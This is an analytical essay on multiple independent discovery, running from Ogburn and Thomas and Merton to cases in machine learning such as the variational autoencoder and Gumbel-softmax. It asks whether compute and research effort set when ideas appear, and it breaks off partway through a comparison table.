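# Multiple independent discovery in machine learning, and whether it shows that ideas arrive when compute and research effort allow

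## Background: repeated discovery and the question it raises for machine learning

In 1985 and 1986, several researchers working separately published the same method for training neural networks (programs that learn from examples), now called backpropagation. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa had written down its mathematical core in 1970, and Paul Werbos had worked out a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis. If several people or groups find the same idea, what can we infer about why it appeared when it did?

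Perhaps the idea would have turned up at about the same date whoever had been at work, because the mathematics existed, computers had become cheap enough to try it on, and enough people were looking. Or perhaps it took people of unusual gifts, and the period happened to have more than one of them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes an old divide in the study of innovation between those who hold that ideas come from the creativity of particular people and groups and those who hold that ideas are "in the air", visible to anyone with the right background knowledge.

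### Ogburn and Thomas's list

Social scientists gave the debate its modern form early in the twentieth century. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber touched on repeated discovery in a 1917 paper, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the idea had been firmly established in sociology since those two works. As a fairly young man, Ogburn had drawn up a list of "great questions", and according to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of them was whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces.

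Ogburn and Thomas searched histories of science and practical invention for discoveries that two or more people seemed to have made independently. Some are famous, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Others have more claimants: four observers reported sunspots in 1611, and the steamboat has five supposed inventors. Ogburn and Thomas asked in their article's title whether inventions are inevitable, and they had in mind cases like the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have thought of. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on technological change, quotes their comment, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" On this view, an invention is mostly a combination of things that already exist. Once those things are available and enough people know about them, somebody will combine them, so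 the individual inventor matters little.

AcaWiki's short summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?* reports 148 cases and three conclusions: inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, nobody can know them in advance, and they do not depend on a single inventor. People who cite the list tend to forget the second conclusion.

Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. One person's version of an idea was often fuller than another's, so they had to judge whether to count the pair. They included Kant and Laplace for the hypothesis that the solar system condensed out of a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out Cesalpino and Harvey on the circulation of the blood because their contributions seemed too unequal. Some of the dates are also far apart. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity to a local scientific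 society in 1865, and the three botanists listed with him came upon them in 1900. A gap of 35 years is little evidence that the state of biology fixed the date to within a few years.

Clancy points out that lists of this kind prove only that several people can have the same idea. They don't show how common this is, because nobody drew them from a survey of all ideas. Ogburn also admitted that he could not explain why a given invention came exactly when it did. The aeroplane had to wait for a light and powerful engine and many other things, and he saw no way to describe them all closely enough to explain why it did not arrive ten years sooner. So the list makes it plausible that many inventions would have come eventually, but it is much weaker evidence about when.

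### Merton's singletons and multiples

The terms *multiple* and *singleton* come from Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). A multiple is an idea that two or more people or groups found independently, whether in the same month or decades apart. A singleton is an idea that only one person or group is known to have found.

Merton held that multiples are the normal case, though most people treat them as curious coincidences. He called singletons the "residual cases, requiring special explanation", as quoted from the paper in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. He also proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons, in part because people working towards a discovery stop when they hear that someone else has made it. He used the physicist Henry Cavendish as an example. Much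 of what Cavendish found was still unknown when he died, so other scientists had no such reason to stop, and they found the same things again.

The words "in principle" make this claim hard to refute, because anyone can call a singleton a multiple that did not have time to happen. The claim therefore needs some independent evidence about how often second discoverers really were working toward the same result.

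Merton wrote in 1963 that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem. He added that nobody had identified these conditions at all well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given span of years. If the number is small enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Merton therefore meant that a discovery is highly probable over some period, with a probability that depends on how many people are trying.

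He also noted that the theory had itself been discovered repeatedly. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many writers who had pointed to repeated discovery and drawn much the same conclusion from it.

### The case for exceptional people

The opposing view, which credits discoveries to exceptional individuals, is also old. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin voiced it in the 1890s in *Social and Ethical Interpretations in Mental Development*. Herbert Spencer's followers explained great thinkers as products of their society. Baldwin thought they had no answer to historical examples such as Aristotle, Pascal and Newton, or to the men who "single-handed and alone" had given the world large parts of its stock of truth. He asked what could limit variation in intellectual power. Large variations are rare, and larger ones rarer still, as one would expect of genius.

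Newton is an awkward example for the view that some discoveries depend on exceptional people, since Ogburn and Thomas list him among the independent discoverers of both calculus and the inverse-square law of gravitation. But the view requires only that some ideas are beyond nearly everybody, so it allows for more than one discoverer. Suppose, for illustration, that in an average decade a field contains 50 people who could find a certain idea. Practically every decade will have at least one, and losing any single person will change little. If the average is instead one half, and such people turn up independently of one another, about six decades in ten will have nobody who could find the idea, and its date will depend on an accident of birth or career. A double discovery does not refute the view, because two exceptional people finding the same thing does not show that ordinary people would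 have found it.

Ogburn offered a partial reply. He argued that inventors come from the few people of great ability found in every large population, and that the spread of inborn ability stays roughly the same from one generation to the next, so it cannot explain why one century produces far more inventions than another. This is a good argument about the overall pace of invention. It is weaker when applied to the date of a single idea, because the spread of ability can stay the same while the one or two most able people change.

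Merton called the two camps' views the heroic theory, on which all basic advances are the work of genius, and the environmental theory, on which the geniuses were dispensable. He thought the theories conflict only when their supporters push them to extremes. He proposed that a scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. Others would in time have made the genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. As evidence, Merton pointed to the many multiple discoveries in which undoubted geniuses had a part. These show that much of what the geniuses found was within other people's reach, but not how long the others would have needed. Very productive scientists will also share more discoveries simply because they make more.

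The proposal can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a genius is worth ten ordinary researchers, and the chance of finding an idea in a given year is proportional to the total effort. In a field with twenty other researchers, the genius supplies a third of the effort, and the expected wait for the idea would be 50% longer without him. In a field with two thousand others, it would be only 0.5% longer. Whether "talent sets the date" may therefore depend less on talent than on how many people are working on the problem.

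### The inputs to research

Merton's knowledge, tools and investigators translate fairly directly into terms that suit machine learning. The *inputs* to research are the things that it draws on, and there are four of them:

- compute, the amount of calculation that researchers can afford;
- researcher effort, the number of trained people at work on a problem and the time that they give to it;
- data, the examples from which programs learn and on which researchers test them;
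- earlier ideas, meaning the results, methods and software that are already available.

Money is not listed separately because it acts through the other inputs, by buying computers and paying salaries. The number of competent people a field employs counts as an input, but their identities do not. The *input thesis* is the claim that the state of the inputs, rather than who happens to be working, largely determines when an idea appears. It does not imply that inputs can produce anything. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this limit with phrenology, the attempt to read a person's mental qualities from the shape of the skull, which could not succeed because no systematic connection between the two exists.

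The thesis has confident supporters in AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses, and they quote Merton in support. As an example from AI, they infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the compute to train a language model as good as GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. That is quick, but the example only covers how soon a company used the hardware once it existed. It doesn't address when the ideas inside GPT-4 appeared, and several of them were years old by 2020. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run a company that aims to automate whole jobs, which their essay argues is inevitable, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice.

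### Some terms from machine learning

A *neural network* is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each animal that the photograph might show. It does this in stages, and each stage is a *layer*. In a simple layer every output has the form

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the numbers that come in from the layer before, f is some fixed function (a common one replaces negative results with zero), and the w's are the *weights*. The weights are the adjustable part. Two networks with the same layout and different weights can behave quite differently.

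*Training* is the search for good weights. The computer runs the network on an example with a known answer, calculates a number L that measures the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce L. To do this it needs the *gradient*, which consists of one slope, ∂L/∂w, for each weight w. The slope is the rate at which L rises as w rises. The computer replaces each w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate all the slopes together in a network of many layers. Without it, or something like it, training a large network would be too slow to be practical.

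*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. For many networks, training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each piece of data, two to run the network and four to calculate the gradient. A network with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion words or parts of words therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. Finding a method usually takes more compute than a single training run, because the total includes all the failed attempts.

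### Why forecasters care

Spending on chips, the size of training runs and the number of researchers all follow trends that people can measure and, at some risk, extrapolate. If these inputs set the pace at which ideas arrive, a forecaster can project progress from them using a research production function, an economic formula that relates the inputs to the rate of improvement in methods. If progress depends on rare insights, the same trends are a poor guide, and ten times the compute may produce ten times as many failed experiments. The 1922 verdict was that inventions are inevitable but that nobody can know them in advance. This is less of an obstacle to forecasting if progress consists of many small ideas, because errors about individual ideas tend to cancel over several hundred of them, but they will not cancel if progress depends on two or three large ones.

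## The argument from repeated discovery, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from repeated discovery to the input thesis has four steps:

1. People often find important ideas independently of one another and within a short time.
2. This would be unlikely unless many people were able to find them.
3. People become able to find an idea when the inputs are in place.
4. So the inputs, and not particular individuals, set the date.

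A count of discoveries can support the first step. The second step is a claim about probability, the third is a claim about causes, and the fourth holds only if the counted ideas are typical of ideas in general.

### The Mechanize essay

The fullest recent statement of the argument is the 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their evidence is that inventors working independently often arrive at the same invention soon after it becomes possible, and that isolated societies develop the same basic technologies.

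They give three examples of inventors working apart. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the liquid. The German engineer Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and the British engineer Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876.

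The argument's example of isolated societies is Spain and the Aztec empire in 1519. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigated farming, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, a concept of zero and officials who collected taxes. The argument also draws on biology, where the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved separately and have much the same parts.

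The Aztec comparison and the eyes suggest that some problems have only a few good solutions, so people who solve them will do so in similar ways. This bears on what people invent, but hardly on when they invent it. Writing, another of the essay's examples, appeared in Mesopotamia and in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years apart. The tree also fixes only part of the order of inventions. Lens-grinding has to come before the telescope, but the telescope could come before or after the steam engine, because neither depends on the other.

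Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's view that multiple independent discovery is the dominant pattern in science, but leave out his later caveat about the number of people at work. They also conclude that nobody can steer technology away from full automation. Drago rejects that conclusion in *Technocalvinism*, but whether technology can be steered is a separate question from what determines when an idea is discovered.

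The three had money at stake when they wrote. Their company, Mechanize, sells the leading AI laboratories simulated jobs in which an AI system practises tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and is trained on the grades it gets. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, measured the potential market by the world's wages, around $60 trillion a year. By September 2026 Google had completed a deal to take on the company's staff, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Their interest in the conclusion doesn't make the argument wrong, but they chose the three near-ties themselves, so those cases can't be treated as a representative sample.

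### The discovery rate

"Inevitable" is too vague a word to test, and a simple formula can replace it. Let N be the number of researchers who are able to find an idea and are working on the problem, and let p be the chance that any one of them finds it in a given year. The discovery rate is then

h = N × p(C, D, K),

where C stands for compute, D for data and K for the stock of earlier ideas. Researcher effort, the remaining input, enters through N. When h is small, it is simply the chance that somebody finds the idea within a year. When h is larger it has to be read as a rate: h = 2 means a chance of about 15% in each month.

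Suppose that h stays constant. The chance that nobody has found the idea after t years is e^(−ht), and the average wait is the area under that curve:

∫₀^∞ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h.

With a constant rate, the time that people have already spent looking makes no difference to how much longer they must expect to wait. If the first finder had missed the idea, perhaps through illness or a lost grant, the field would therefore have needed another 1/h years on average. The *counterfactual delay* is how much later an idea would have appeared had its first finder not found it, and its expected value is 1/h. (If the finder leaves the field altogether, N falls by one and the delay is a little longer. With many researchers the difference is negligible.)

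Suppose a field has 100 able researchers. If computers are slow and each researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of making the discovery, then h = 0.1, and losing the finder would delay the discovery by an expected ten years. If faster computers raise each researcher's chance to 2%, then h = 2 and the expected delay falls to six months, even though the researchers are the same.

The number of researchers matters as much as their individual chances. Merton used this point against funding bodies that wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying for only one or a few projects on each problem. If a funder cuts the 100 researchers in the second case to five, h falls from 2 back to 0.1.

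So far every researcher has had the same chance. If the chances differ, then

h = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N,

and the loss of person i leaves a rate of h − pᵢ. Suppose that h is 2 but that one person supplies 1.9 of it. Without her the rate is 0.1, and the expected delay is ten years instead of six months. This is the view that credits discoveries to exceptional people, written in the same notation. Its supporters and their opponents could agree completely about h and still disagree about who supplies it.

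### How the evidence bears on each step

Most of the counting concerns the first step. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to test it without using a hand-compiled list. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations each and a high score on a "disruption index". A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without also citing the works it built on, which suggests that it has replaced them. Li and colleagues treat two such papers as versions of one discovery if they have the same most-cited reference, because both displaced the same earlier work. They found that breakthroughs come in multiples by this measure, which they take as support for Merton.

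The measure is loose. One of their cases pairs Alonzo Church with Alan Turing, who both reworked Gödel's results on the limits of proof in the 1930s, but Church's lambda calculus and Turing's machine are quite different constructions. Another is the double helix, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's unpublished data. A shared reference also doesn't show that two papers were close in time, as the first step requires.

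Li and colleagues also found that the number of papers per discovery has a long tail, with a few very large groups, both in their own data and in Merton's cases. We should expect a long tail if h differs greatly from one idea to the next. In that case, there is no single discovery rate for ideas, and the word "important" in the first step matters a good deal. Clancy, who reviewed surveys of whole fields, concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that we know will be big and much less common for the rest.

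The second step is less obvious than it sounds, because a near-tie is evidence about h and only indirectly about N. Suppose again that h is 2, and that rivals keep working after the first discovery. If 100 people contribute equally to that rate, the chance of a second finder within a year is 86%. If one person contributes 1.9 of the 2, the chance is about 13%, so a prompt second discovery counts heavily against the lone genius. But if just two people contribute half each, the chance is still 63%, so a prompt second discovery hardly helps distinguish two able people from a hundred. Chance will also produce some near-ties among thousands of ideas, even when h is low for each one.

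Testing the third step requires identifying the inputs an idea needed without looking at when it was found. Otherwise, "the inputs were in place" may only mean that somebody succeeded. This is easier in machine learning than in most of the fields Ogburn and Thomas covered, because historians can often estimate how much compute a method needs and when researchers could first afford it. Another test is to compare communities with similar inputs and little contact. The third step predicts that they will find much the same things, but Clancy cites accounts of American mathematicians who went decades without results that their Soviet colleagues had.

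The fourth step has a good argument behind it, as long as it is confined to multiples. If Héroult really worked independently of Hall, then without Hall the world would have had the aluminium process by the time Héroult found it, or earlier if a third person had found it first. The time between the first two discoveries is therefore an upper limit on how long the discovery would have been delayed without the first discoverer. Merton argued that we know another scientist would have made the discovery because another scientist did make it.

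A singleton has no second finder, so it provides no such limit. Extending the conclusion to singletons requires Merton's further claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons often lack a second finder only because of *foreclosure* (rivals stop their work once they learn of the first publication). That may be true of many singletons, but we can't establish it from the near-ties.

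Clancy has made a rough estimate for ideas in general. In several of the surveys he reviews, about 2–3% of projects or findings have an independent double. If an idea dropped by its author has a 2–3% chance of being published by somebody else in each later year, 54–67% of such ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years. In the notation above, h is 0.02 to 0.03 and the expected delay is 33 to 50 years, which is far too long to call such ideas inevitable on any useful timescale.

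Clancy notes two weaknesses in the estimate, which treats all ideas alike and assumes that the yearly chance, h, stays constant. The second matters a great deal in a field whose inputs are growing quickly. If h starts at 0.1 and doubles every two years, the expected delay is about 3.6 years, rather than the ten years implied by a constant h. Growth in the inputs therefore makes individuals matter less, even for ideas that are hard to find at first, but only if h responds to the inputs, which must be shown to establish the input thesis.

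### Three strengths of the input thesis

People who say that inputs set the date of an idea may mean any of three things.

- Threshold: h is practically zero until the inputs reach a certain level and then jumps to several per year, so that somebody finds the idea within months.
- Rate: h rises steadily with the inputs. More compute and more researchers make the idea likelier each year, but its date can still vary by several years or more.
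- Necessity: h is zero without certain inputs. Once they exist it may be high or low, and the thesis does not say which.

Hardly anyone disputes the necessity version. Even people who credit discoveries to genius can accept it, since Newton needed Kepler's laws. It only limits how early an idea can appear.

Barnett and colleagues move from the weakest version to the strongest without saying so. Their example of the telescope, which needs lenses, illustrates necessity, but a page later they say technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are in place, which is the threshold version. The telescope fits that version badly, because Europeans had been grinding lenses for spectacles since about 1300 and the first known telescopes date from 1608. The early lenses may have been too poor, but then the missing input was a better lens, and a defender of the threshold version has to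 say how good a lens was needed before looking at when the telescope appeared.

Although Li and colleagues discuss inevitability, they conclude that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which is closer to the rate version.

The table compares these versions with two rivals. On the pure chance view, an idea is equally likely to be found in any year, regardless of the inputs. On the exceptional-individual view, one or two people account for nearly all of h. The "gap" is the time between the first discovery and the second, assuming the second finder does not stop work after hearing about the first.

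| View | Gaps between finders | Timing relative to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nearly always short, a matter of months | Soon after the needed compute becomes affordable |
| Rate | About 1/h on average, so shorter as the inputs grow | Likelier as compute grows, with a scatter of years |
| Necessity only | Any length | Never before the needed compute, possibly decades after |
| Pure chance | Irregular, and no shorter when inputs grow | No relation |
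| Exceptional individuals | Mostly long; short when two such people work on the same problem | Follows the careers of particular people, once the idea is feasible |

A single short gap between discoveries is compatible with every row of the table, though surprising in some. A collection of short gaps is better evidence, but foreclosure distorts it. A rival who would have needed five more years usually stops when the first paper appears, so no second discovery is recorded. Historians therefore observe shorter gaps than those in the table, whichever view is correct. Foreclosure does not affect the date of the first discovery, so its timing relative to compute is the cleaner test for ideas whose compute requirements can be worked out.

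## When two discoveries count as the same idea, and as independent

To count repeated discoveries, one has to decide when two works contain the same idea and when their authors reached it independently. A looser standard for either raises the count.

Niehans (1992), in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, gives an example from economics. In 1854 Hermann Heinrich Gossen contributed the rule that people do best when the last mark they spend brings the same benefit in every use. Defined this way, the idea has three discoverers: Gossen, Jevons (1871) and Walras (1874). Carl Menger, whose book also came out in 1871, doesn't count because he didn't reach this rule. People sometimes credit Gossen instead with the observation that a second unit of anything brings less benefit than the first, and then look for forerunners as far back as antiquity. Niehans considers that observation everyday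 wisdom, which anyone of average intelligence can rediscover on any day.

The historian Thomas Kuhn discusses a more extreme case in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in the 1770s, but his sample was impure. Kuhn argues that collecting impure oxygen can't be enough to count as discovering it, because everyone who ever bottled air had done that.

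### Energy conservation: four finders or twelve

In 1959 Kuhn published a study of the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes its form while the total stays the same. He named twelve people who had each reached a significant part of it, most of them between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes the passage in which Kuhn sorts them by what they had:

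- Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz stated a general principle and also applied it quantitatively.
- Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann and Hirn held that heat and work are interchangeable at a fixed rate, and calculated the rate, but went no further than heat and work.
- Mohr, Grove, Faraday and Liebig held that a single "force" appears as heat, electricity, motion and so on, and that nothing can create or destroy it. They gave no figures.

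Four people count as discoverers if the idea requires both the general principle and a conversion rate between heat and work. Eight count if the conversion rate is enough, a different but overlapping eight if the principle is enough, and twelve if either is enough. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, extends the list to 20.

Even the four in the strictest group held different ideas. The Danish engineer Ludvig Colding began from a religious conviction that the forces of nature express God's essence and so cannot perish. According to *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh, 2009), he counted thought as one form of these forces, and argued in 1856 that the natural forces must continuously decline because intellectual life grows at their expense. So in his scheme, what physicists now call energy was not conserved. James Joule of Manchester wanted to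 know how much work his electric motors did for the zinc they used up. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, describe how this led him to measure the exchange between heat and work. In 1845 he reported that the work done by 890 pounds falling one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.

Kragh remarks that only hindsight lets us see that Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing. Researchers at the time don't seem to have thought of it as one shared discovery. Kipnis went through about 200 papers and books from the three decades after the first announcements, and found that they often discussed the "mechanical equivalent of heat", the amount of work equivalent to a given amount of heat, which Joule had measured, but rarely "energy conservation". Of 25 articles from 1845 to 1850, 14 cited Joule, eight cited Mayer and none cited Colding.

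Kuhn's list is good evidence that many people in the 1830s and 1840s were interested in how one natural force turns into another, but not that any of the twelve could have replaced any other. If Joule had never worked on heat, Faraday's general statement would not have supplied the missing measurement.

### Patinkin's central message

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter standard in a 1983 article, *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message*. As he restated it in *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory* (1989), a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it is part of the central message of his writings, which is how we can tell that he "really meant it".

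He had in mind John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), which explains how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment. Some economists think that Michał Kalecki in Poland, or a group of economists in Stockholm, found the theory independently. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?* Patinkin rejects both claims, because Kalecki and the Swedes focused on largely different problems from Keynes's.

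*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the test neglects what sociologists know about how knowledge develops. A more practical difficulty is that readers can disagree about the central message. If they take Keynes's message to be only that demand fixes employment for a given rate of investment, Kalecki's claim may look stronger than if they include the rest of the book.

Patinkin's test is about credit, whereas the input thesis is about what people were able to find. An author who puts a correct formula in an appendix and does nothing further with it has still shown that somebody could find it. But the test guards well against hindsight, because once we know that an idea is important, we easily read it into older sentences whose authors meant something vaguer.

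In machine learning, authors usually write their methods as formulas or step-by-step procedures, so a fairly exact rule is possible. Two works contain the same idea if a reader could turn one work's method into the other's by renaming symbols or choosing settings that the authors already allowed, and if the method is central to both.

### Degrees of independence

Independence is clearest when two researchers had no contact and shared only long-established knowledge. More often, neither knew the other's result, but both had recently read the same paper or seen the same demonstration. If one knew the other's result beforehand, the second discovery is not independent and is not evidence about whether anyone would have found the idea unaided.

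When two groups find an idea at nearly the same time after reading the same recent paper, the near-tie shows that the groups were replaceable, but it doesn't show that the paper's author was. Suppose that the discovery rate for some idea is 0.05 per year, that a new paper raises it to 2, and that two groups who have read the paper find the idea within the next year. If either group had been missing, the expected delay would have been about six months. If nobody had written the paper, and no substitute had appeared, the expected wait would have been 20 years.

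Independence is also hard to verify, because the main evidence is usually the discoverers' own word. Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding had worked in complete ignorance of one another. *Kuhn Revisited* disputes this for the longer list, arguing that virtually everyone on it either had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had recognised. The paper also says that Justus Liebig's confused criticism of a "vital force" in living things prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about where animals get their heat and capacity for work.

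Niehans points out that multiple discoveries are a by-product of poor communication. If communication were perfect, the first discovery would prevent any later independent ones. In 1915 Eugen Slutsky published, in Italian, a way of separating the two effects that a price change has on demand, and in 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen found it again without having noticed his work. Such a long gap would be hard to believe in machine learning today, because researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them. The longer the first paper has been public, the harder it is to believe that a later discovery was independent, so in nearly all the well-documented cases the discoveries were close together in time.

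### Close pairs in machine learning

**The variational autoencoder.** This is a network that learns to produce new examples, such as pictures of faces, from a short list of hidden numbers z. During training a second network, the recognition model, looks at a real example and estimates which z might have produced it, giving a mean μ and a spread σ. The computer then draws z at random from that range and checks how well the first network rebuilds the example. The difficulty is the random draw. To improve the recognition model, the computer needs to know how the error changes with μ and σ, and it cannot calculate a slope through a roll of the dice. The solution is to write

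z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise from a fixed bell curve. All the chance is now in ε, which the network doesn't control, and the slopes are simple: ∂z/∂μ = 1 and ∂z/∂σ = ε.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published this in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Less than a month later, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra at DeepMind in London presented the same construction in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014). Their version has several layers of hidden numbers and uses a matrix in place of σ, but a reader can get from one method to the other with the rule above. Both groups state that they worked independently, and the method is the central message of both papers.

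If we define the idea more loosely, as a way of calculating slopes through a random draw, it had been available for decades before the near-tie. Rezende and colleagues trace the mathematical identities for bell curves to Price (1958) and Bonnet (1964), and note that Opper and Archambeau had used them for a related purpose in 2009 and Graves for training neural networks in 2011. The new part, which two groups found within a month of each other, was combining the looser idea with a recognition model.

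**Gumbel-softmax and the Concrete distribution.** These are two names for one solution to a similar problem, in which the random choice is between categories, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". An older method, the Gumbel-Max trick, makes such a choice by giving each category i a score ψᵢ (the logarithm of its relative probability), adding a random number gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and picking the category with the highest total. This gives every category exactly the right chance of winning. But a small change in a score usually leaves the winner the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The new method replaces the single winner with a set of shares:

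yᵢ = exp((ψᵢ + gᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp((ψⱼ + gⱼ)/λ).

The shares change smoothly with the scores, so the computer can calculate slopes. The temperature, λ, determines how close the result is to a single choice. If the totals for three categories are 1.0, 0.2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 55%, 25% and 20%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first category more than 99.9%.

Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh published the formula in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), and Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole published it a day later in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). Later researchers treat the two as interchangeable. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) gives both names for one distribution, and *Concrete Subspace Learning based Interference Elimination for Multi-task Model Fusion* (2023) gives the formula and calls it only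 "Concrete".

This pair is the clearest example here of two papers presenting the same idea, but the case for their independence is weaker. Both cite work on the Gumbel-Max trick that Maddison and two other colleagues had published in 2014, so one of the discoverers had helped supply the other group's starting point. Without him, both groups might have been slower, though probably not by much, since *The Concrete Distribution* also lists several earlier sources for the trick.

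**Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants.** Three groups published closely related methods in the autumn of 2022. Each trains a network to turn random noise into data by moving it along a path in small steps. Take a point of pure noise x₀ and a real example x₁, and join them with a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network is given xₜ and t, but not the two ends of the line, and learns to predict the velocity. Many lines pass near any point, so it learns the average of their velocities. To make a new picture, the computer starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities.

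Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu called their version rectified flow and added a second round of training that straightens the paths so that fewer steps are enough. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden allowed any smooth path between x₀ and x₁, and their main example was a curved one. Yaron Lipman and colleagues at Meta and the Weizmann Institute derived their version, flow matching, from probability theory. Their straight-line case becomes the formula above when one small constant is zero. All three groups could build on work by Yang Song and colleagues from 2020, which had shown that diffusion models, then the leading image generators, can also run by following a velocity without added noise. All three groups found the principle of training on velocities, but if the idea is defined by the straight line, only the rectified flow and flow matching groups clearly found it.

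**Speculative decoding and speculative sampling.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full run of the model. In the faster method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model then checks them all in a single run. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for token x and p(x) the large model's. The computer keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). A token can therefore come out in two ways, and the chances add up to

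min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

Speculative decoding produces text with exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written it alone. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published the method in November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind published it in February 2023, with the same acceptance rule. Chen and colleagues describe the two projects as concurrent and independent. But both teams worked for companies owned by Alphabet, and both knew a 2018 method by Mitchell Stern, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit, which also proposed several tokens and checked them together but did not reproduce the statistics of random sampling. If the idea is only to draft quickly and then check in parallel, it dates from 2018 at the latest.

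**DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.** On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released reports on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Both companies trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a grade for each and shifts towards the kind that earned higher grades. For problems with checkable answers, the grade depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. Both methods compared each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question. If three of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375, so each right attempt counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375. Both companies also left out two more elaborate techniques that many researchers had expected to need: a search through a tree of possible next steps, and a separate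 grader that scores each step.

The two methods' exact update formulas differ, so under the strict rule they are related but not the same idea. Both teams also had a strong common stimulus. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, but it did not publish the method. Researchers elsewhere then knew that the approach worked, which probably raised the discovery rate a good deal. DeepSeek had published the comparison with a group average in February 2024, so Moonshot's researchers could have read it. The Allen Institute for AI had described training on checkable answers in November 2024.

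The table gives the date each work first became public. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, this is the day the companies released their reports, and for the others it is the date of the first version on the preprint server arXiv.

| Methods | First public dates | Gap from first to last | What was the same | Shared recent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (two groups) | 20 December 2013; 16 January 2014 | 27 days | z = μ + σε with a recognition model | Work on fitting probability models to large data sets, to 2013 |
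| Concrete distribution; Gumbel-softmax | 2 November 2016; 3 November 2016 | 1 day | The whole formula | 2014 work on the Gumbel-Max trick |
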